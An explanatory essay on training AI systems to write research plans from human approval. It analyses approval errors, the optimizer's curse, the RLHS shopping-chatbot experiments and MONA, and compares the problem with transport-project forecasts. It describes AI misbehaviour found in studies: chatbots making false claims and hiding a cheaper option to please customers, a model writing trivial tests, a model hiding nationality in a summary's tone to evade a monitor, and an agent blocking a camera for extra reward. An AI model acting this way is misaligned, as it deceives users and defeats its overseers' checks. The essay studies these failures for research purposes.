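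| Planted flaws | Comparison with the original plan, delay and rejection, for the inserted flaws | All three for every other flaw, and for comparison with a different alternative | Expert time to insert each flaw, plus the evaluator's reading time |
| Rubrics | Delay and rejection, since every plan gets a score at once | Comparison, because nobody sees the result of either option; a high score may not predict a good result | Little per plan with an AI grader, or 45 minutes for an expert to compare two plans |

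## What training for approval does when errors are never reported back

An evaluator who approves one unsound plan may waste a year of a laboratory's work. If a developer trains a model on her verdicts, the same mistake can affect every plan the model writes afterwards, because training favours whatever wins approval. Developers already reward models for writing research plans that meet rubrics. In the experiments on answers, training for approval led people to accept more wrong answers. The harm to plans depends on how large the approval errors are compared with the real differences between plans.

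### Picking the plan that looks best

A very simple way to optimise for approval is to have a model write 16 plans and keep the one that the evaluator scores highest. Let a plan's value be its expected advantage over the stated alternative, so that a plan is sound if its value is above zero. The evaluator's score is this value plus her approval error. Suppose value and error are independent, both follow a normal distribution with an average of zero, and the 16 plans are independent draws. If v is the spread (standard deviation) of value and e the spread of error, the winning plan has on average

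value = 1.766 × v² / √(v² + e²)

error = 1.766 × e² / √(v² + e²).

The number 1.766 is the expected highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The results below are for v = 1.

| Spread of error | Winner's average score | Part that is value | Part that is error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.97 | 1.58 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 3.95 | 0.79 | 3.16 |

The less accurate evaluator's winning plan scores twice as high as the more accurate evaluator's, but is worth half as much. Selection still helps with either evaluator. Half of all plans in this model are sound, compared with about 80% of the winners when the errors are large and over 99% when they are small.

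The false approval rate changes much more. Suppose the evaluator with the larger errors approves any plan that she scores at 2 or above. With the same judgement, she approves 9% of the unsound plans when she reads plans at random and 93% of the unsound ones when she reads only the winners, because an unsound plan rarely wins unless she has overrated it. But the share of her approved plans that fail drops from 24% to 19%, since the winners are also better plans on average. A laboratory that followed only its approved plans would therefore see a small improvement.

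A larger search increases both the winning plan's value and its error. With 1,000 plans instead of 16, the value rises from 0.79 to 1.45 and the error from 3.16 to 5.80.

The result that value keeps rising assumes that value and error are independent. But leaving out a major cost may make a plan look better and also make it worse. If ρ is the correlation between value and error, and v and e are their spreads, choosing the highest score lowers the average value whenever ρ is below −v/e. With a value spread of 1 and an error spread of 2, this happens at any correlation below −0.5. With an error spread of 0.5, it can't happen, because the correlation would have to be below −2 and no correlation is below −1.

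The assumption that the evaluator's errors are normally distributed also matters. If the evaluator overrates a few plans by an enormous amount, a large enough search will find them, and they may be no better than plans picked at random. Training can also teach the model to write plans that the evaluator overrates even more, rather than only selecting from a fixed set.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option overestimates its value by 0.85 on average.

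The curse is weaker when the options differ in true value. If their true values are one unit apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. At three units apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. Smith and Winkler (2007) published these numbers in a correction after a consultant found an error in their simulation. The original paper had given 0.22 instead of 0.54, so the curse is more persistent than it first appeared.

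AI-written research ideas scored lower after people carried them out. This curse may partly explain the drop, since the AI agent's ideas had been through some selection before any expert rated them.

Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which in the model of 16 plans means multiplying each score by v² / (v² + e²). With an error spread of 2, the factor is 0.2, and the winner's score of 3.95 becomes 0.79, which is its average true value. This removes the disappointment but doesn't improve the choice, because the same plan still wins if every score shrinks by the same factor.

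The adjustment also requires knowing how much of the variation in scores is error. If an evaluator's scores have a spread of 2.24, the plans' true values could have a spread of 1 and the evaluator's errors a spread of 2, or the other way round. In the first case 20% of the winner's apparent advantage is real, and in the second 80%. The scores look the same in both cases, so someone has to compare at least some of them with results.

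### When verdicts become the training data

A developer can check evaluators' approvals of answers against an answer key and correct the wrong approvals before the next round of training. For year-long plans, the developer may have nothing to train on except the evaluators' verdicts.

Suppose an evaluator likes plans with a week-by-week schedule. She approves 70% of those and 30% of the rest. Half of each kind are sound, but she can't tell which. In a batch where half of the plans have schedules, she approves 50%. The developer trains a reward model on her verdicts, and it learns to score plans with schedules higher. The developer then trains the planning model on those scores, and it puts a schedule in every plan, so the evaluator approves 70%. Half of the plans are still unsound, but she now approves 70% of the unsound ones, up from 50%.

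Collecting more of her verdicts wouldn't help, because the reward model would copy her preference more exactly. Testing the reward model on verdicts it hadn't seen would make the problem harder to notice, because the model would score well by predicting her mistakes. If the developer added the new approvals to the training data, they would count as further evidence that schedules work.

The laboratory could discover the mistake by carrying out enough of the first batch of approved plans to see that those with schedules did no better than those without. But it would have to do this before training removed the plans without schedules, because afterwards it would have nothing to compare the others with.

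The model might have information that would correct the evaluator, but training for approval gives it no reason to volunteer grounds for rejecting its own plan. A commenter on Arbital's article about informed oversight raises this problem. An agent solving a Sudoku can show that its answer is right, but in some tasks there is no short proof that a proposal is good, only a proof that it is bad. The commenter asks how an overseer could get the agent in such a task to reveal the arguments against its own work.

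### Advice rated before and after the consequences

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a system learns from ratings that people give too early. They proposed an alternative, "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation" (RLHS), in which evaluators see simulated consequences before rating.

They define two values for a conversation between a person and an AI adviser. Let z be the person's state of mind after the conversation, θ her preferences and s the state of the world. EU(s, z; θ) is the utility she can expect if the world is in state s and she acts on what she now believes. The *foresight value* is

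V_foresight = E[EU(s, z; θ)], with s drawn from b(s | z),

where b is her own belief about the world after the conversation. The *hindsight value* is

V_hindsight = E[EU(s, z; θ)], with s drawn from P(s | w),

where P is the belief of a separate world model and w is the information that model has. Her state of mind affects what she does in both formulas. In the foresight value it also affects what she thinks will happen as a result, and the adviser can influence that.

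Suppose a customer gains 1 from buying a television if it has 8K resolution and loses 1 if it doesn't. The chance that it does is 10%, but a chatbot convinces her it is 90%. Her foresight value for buying it is 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8. The hindsight value, calculated with an accurate world model, is 0.1 − 0.9, or −0.8. If the chatbot had told her the truth, she would have bought nothing and both values would be zero. Training on foresight therefore rewards the chatbot for a false claim that training on hindsight would penalise.

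Liang and colleagues built advice settings for shopping, restaurant recommendations and online courses. In each, a chatbot helped a customer choose between three options. The chatbot could see a table of eight features for each option, but the customer had to ask about them. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers, gave the feedback and simulated the outcomes. True utility was −1 if the customer's choice lacked the feature she required and 0 if she chose nothing. If her choice was suitable, utility was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price she paid.

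In the shopping simulations, training a small model on immediate feedback produced an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true utility of −0.71. Training on simulated hindsight produced a rating of 0.41 and a utility of 0.18. Immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered utility in the other two settings. So approval training can lower true value, not only fail to raise it. False claims about the products pleased customers and led them to buy the wrong thing, which violates the assumption that value and error are independent.

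The researchers then tested two versions of a chatbot on 200 people, using ten shopping scenarios. Half the participants used a version trained on immediate feedback, and half used a version trained on simulated hindsight. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could also say they wanted to return the product, which the researchers counted as regret.

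| Measure | Training on immediate feedback | Training on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The second rating revealed a difference between the two chatbots that the immediate ratings did not. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the immediate ratings had no significant correlation with true utility, so a developer could not have used them to tell which customers it had served well.

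The study is strong evidence that early ratings can mislead in this kind of task. But the participants were shopping for an assigned product with nothing of their own at stake, and the researchers didn't test the restaurant or course advisers on people. The consequence, such as whether a television has 8K resolution, was also already a fact when the customer made her choice, which makes it closer to an answer than to the result of a year's research.

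### Can a simulation replace the result?

Liang and colleagues make a stronger claim that would matter a great deal for plans. They argue that simulated outcomes can reduce the problem even if the world model is inaccurate. Its mistakes, they reason, don't depend on what the adviser told the person, so the adviser has no incentive to distort them. To test this, they replaced the large world model with the small model they were training. True utility was 0.12, slightly below the 0.18 with the large model and still far above −0.71.

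That result shows that a weaker simulator can be good enough for shopping, but not that independent mistakes are harmless. The model of 16 plans also assumed that errors were independent of value, and selection still favoured plans with large errors. Suppose a simulator wrongly treats an unstable compound as stable. Plans that use the compound would earn high rewards, so a planning model could learn to produce them without trying to deceive the simulator.

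Keeping the simulator independent is also harder when the system's output is a plan. In the shop, the simulator's input has to include which television the customer bought, but it can leave out the sales conversation. To simulate a research plan, the simulator needs the plan itself, which the system under training wrote. If the plan includes a claim that a suitable dataset exists, the simulator may treat it as true, just as a human evaluator might. Researchers could remove the plan's arguments and give the simulator only a list of actions, but that list can easily still contain claims about the world.

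In one failure in the shopping task, the chatbot trained on simulated hindsight misled a customer who wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. It recommended a $950 model and said it was the only suitable one, although a $770 model also had adjustable racks. The simulated customers used in its training had learned whether their purchase met the requirement, but not what the other products were like, so they had no reason to penalise a chatbot for hiding a better option. An evaluator who sees a simulation of a plan but not of its alternative also wouldn't learn whether the alternative was better.

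Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may be inadequate for complex processes with many stages. Their own theory gives an idea of how much can be missing. They add up rewards over time and reduce each later reward by a factor γ per period. If an evaluator sees the consequences over N periods, her comparison of two options can be wrong by up to

γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ),

where R is the range of possible rewards in one period. Suppose each month counts 10% less than the one before, and R is 1. Then the error could be as large as 6.6 after three months of consequences and 2.5 after twelve, compared with a largest possible difference of 10 over all time. These limits also assume that the consequences she sees are accurate. A simulator that goes wrong in the second month could make the later months worse than useless.

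### The case against rewarding outcomes

Early ratings can mislead, but Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) argue in *MONA* against rewarding advanced systems for real results, even when those results are available. They worry about *multi-step reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward through a bad strategy whose steps work only in combination. An overseer may approve each step without noticing what the steps achieve together.

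Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such strategies because it chooses an action a in state s to maximise

r(s, a) + E[later rewards].

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgement:

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. Christiano's similar proposal let the overseer look at early results, but Farquhar and colleagues say the forecast should not use what actually happened after the action. The system has no reason to prepare a trick that pays off later, because it won't receive the later reward for the earlier step.

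The method was tested in three environments. The language model Gemini 1.5 Flash carried out the tasks in the first two, and a simple simulated agent carried out the task in the third.

| Task | Exploit learned by ordinary training | Result with MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Wrote correct but trivial tests that poor code could pass | Lower measured reward, but better code on separate tests |
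| Summarise a loan application without nationality, then decide | Hid nationality in the tone of the summary | About the best decisions possible without using nationality |
| Push one block into a hole while a camera watches | Blocked the camera and pushed in two blocks for extra reward | Pushed in one block, as intended |

The loan task shows how hard such a strategy can be to see. In the researchers' artificial data, the applicant's nationality always indicated the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to describe the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, and then based its decision on the tone of that description. Its decisions would have looked excellent to anyone who judged it only by its results.

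Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing the approval on results. A fixed copy of the model read each loan summary and made a decision, and they rewarded the summary according to how that decision turned out. The model again learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone, because doing so helped the fixed copy. Looking only one step ahead didn't prevent this, because the approval already included the later result.

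These are small, artificial tasks designed to make the exploit possible. In the programming task, the researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. In the loan task, they once accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality instead of penalising it, and the results hardly changed. MONA's success in the loan task seems to have come from removing the later reward, so it is weak evidence of how well an overseer's approval can guide a system.

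#### What MONA gives up

A system trained this way will tend to miss good strategies that its overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", which looked like a mistake to top Go players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would have given it a low score. In 2025 they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' mistakes. They proposed it for much more capable systems.

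The method also depends on how good the approval is. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the forecasts match the value of the best possible strategy, MONA will find an optimal strategy. When they added random errors to the forecasts in the block-pushing task, the short-sighted agent did worse as the errors grew, but an agent that looked a few steps further ahead could often still do the task without blocking the camera. Random errors are a fairly gentle test because they don't favour any particular bad strategy. An evaluator who consistently likes schedules, or overlooks a particular kind of flaw, would teach the system to exploit that bias.

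Farquhar and colleagues prove that a system trained with MONA still has an incentive to influence its approval score, for example by making a human rater think an action will turn out well. They call this *single-step reward hacking* and say that other methods must deal with it. They recommend limiting each step to the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately.

That advice is hard to follow for plans. If a model submits a year-long research plan for approval all at once, the whole plan is one step, and MONA offers no protection against flaws inside it. The developer could have the model seek approval month by month, but the value of January's work may depend entirely on what the model does in June, so an evaluator who can't forecast the year may not be able to predict how much January's work will contribute.

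Asking better forecasters can help, but accurate forecasts can also lead the overseer to reward an exploit. Farquhar and colleagues consider letting a prediction market decide how much approval an action deserves. In the loan task, traders might notice the hidden information, correctly predict that the decision will earn a high reward, and bid the summary up. The overseer would then be rewarding the exploit.

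#### Persuasive forecasts and staged results

Farquhar and colleagues accept that the hindsight method addresses the single-step problem of models telling people what they want to hear, but they think it invites multi-step exploits. They consider forecasts combined with better oversight safer for future systems that outperform people.

The two sets of experiments are compatible because the systems could influence different things. The shopping chatbot could change what the customer believed about a television but not the television itself, so results are a better reward in that situation. The programming model could write the tests later used to judge its code, and in that situation forecasts may be better.

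Research plans can combine both problems. A persuasive description can mislead the evaluator before the work starts. If the system also sets the plan's measures of success, it can choose ones that are easy to meet, much like the trivial tests. And if the same system does the research and writes the report, it may influence the evidence the evaluator sees afterward.

One reasonable compromise is to train evaluators on the results of projects the system had no part in, then reward the system based on their forecasts for its plans. The system couldn't have staged those results. This should make approval more accurate without rewarding the system for the outcomes of its own actions, though the evaluators would still need correction if its plans began to fool them in new ways.

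### Approved railways, bridges and roads

Governments have chosen between persuasive plans for much longer than AI developers have. Promoters of a new railway forecast its cost and passenger numbers, and a favorable forecast helps them win funding. The actual figures become known years later, when the promoters already have the money.

*Survival of the Un-fittest* (Flyvbjerg, 2013) compared forecasts with results for large transport projects. Of 258 projects in 20 countries, nine out of ten went over budget. The average overrun was 44.7% for rail, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4% for roads. In a separate set of 208 projects, rail passenger traffic averaged 51.4% below the forecast, while road traffic averaged 9.5% above it. Cost forecasts did not become more accurate over the 70 years the study covered.

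One of his examples is the Channel Tunnel between Britain and France, which cost 80% more to build than planned and brought in half the forecast revenue. A later evaluation concluded that the British economy would have been better off without it.

Flyvbjerg rejects honest error as the main explanation, because honest errors should fall on both sides of the truth and shrink with experience. He also doubts that unconscious optimism could survive so long among professionals. He thinks the main reason is competition for funds, which rewards promoters for understating costs and overstating benefits. A planner told interviewers that people in his position often know a budget is too low but find it hard to say so. Flyvbjerg argues that the projects that look best on paper have the most exaggerated forecasts and therefore turn out worst in practice.

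Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, object that the same pattern of nine overruns in ten projects can appear without any deception. Overruns can be seen only in projects that get built, and forecasts influence which ones do. Even if the forecasts for all proposed projects were right on average, the chosen projects would tend to be those whose errors made them look better than they were. Similarly, in the model of 16 plans with an error spread of 2, over 99% of the winners are worth less than their scores, although the evaluator is unbiased and nobody has lied.

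The lack of improvement over 70 years doesn't prove dishonesty either, because selection will keep producing overruns as long as forecasts contain errors and influence which projects go ahead. But selection alone doesn't explain the interviews, and it would normally make road traffic fall short of its forecasts too. Actual road traffic was slightly higher than forecast, so either the traffic forecasts had little influence on which roads went ahead, or something besides selection was at work. Dishonesty and selection are probably both part of the explanation. When promoters exaggerate by different amounts, forecast errors vary more, and selection then favours the projects whose promoters exaggerate most.

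The selection model alone doesn't support Flyvbjerg's claim that the worst projects get built. In that model, the chosen projects fall furthest short of their forecasts but are still better than average. They would be worse than average only if promoters exaggerated weak projects much more than strong ones. That is plausible, since promoters of weak projects have more to hide, but the size of the overruns doesn't show that it happened. Eliasson and Fosgerau found in examples from a project database that the ratio of forecast benefits to forecast costs was still useful for choosing projects, even when both forecasts were highly uncertain.

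The size of an overrun also depends on how it is measured. Flyvbjerg measures from the estimate at the time of the decision to build, and he notes that the scope of major projects often changes considerably afterwards. If a city adds two stations to an approved railway, their cost can appear as an overrun even if the original estimate was accurate and the stations were worth the money.

Flyvbjerg recommends that planners who want accurate forecasts use *reference class forecasting*, which adjusts a forecast using the results of similar finished projects. Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist whose work inspired the method, once belonged to a team that expected to write a school curriculum in 18 to 30 months. When asked about similar groups, the team's expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished eight years later,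 and schools rarely used the curriculum.

For British rail projects, the method adds 40% to the estimated cost if the funder accepts an even chance of an overrun, and 68% if it accepts only a 10% chance. An estimate of £4 billion would become about £5.6 billion or £6.7 billion. The method is similar to Smith and Winkler's adjustment and has some of the same limits. Adding 40% to every railway's estimate changes how railways compare with roads, but not which railway looks cheapest. Promoters who expect the increase might lower their estimates to offset it.

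The method has a clear advantage over correcting an evaluator with more of her own verdicts because it bases the adjustment on what finished projects actually cost. A city planning a railway can find dozens of similar projects, but a laboratory with a novel research plan may struggle to find even a few, especially if an AI system wrote its plan and people wrote the plans for all the finished projects.
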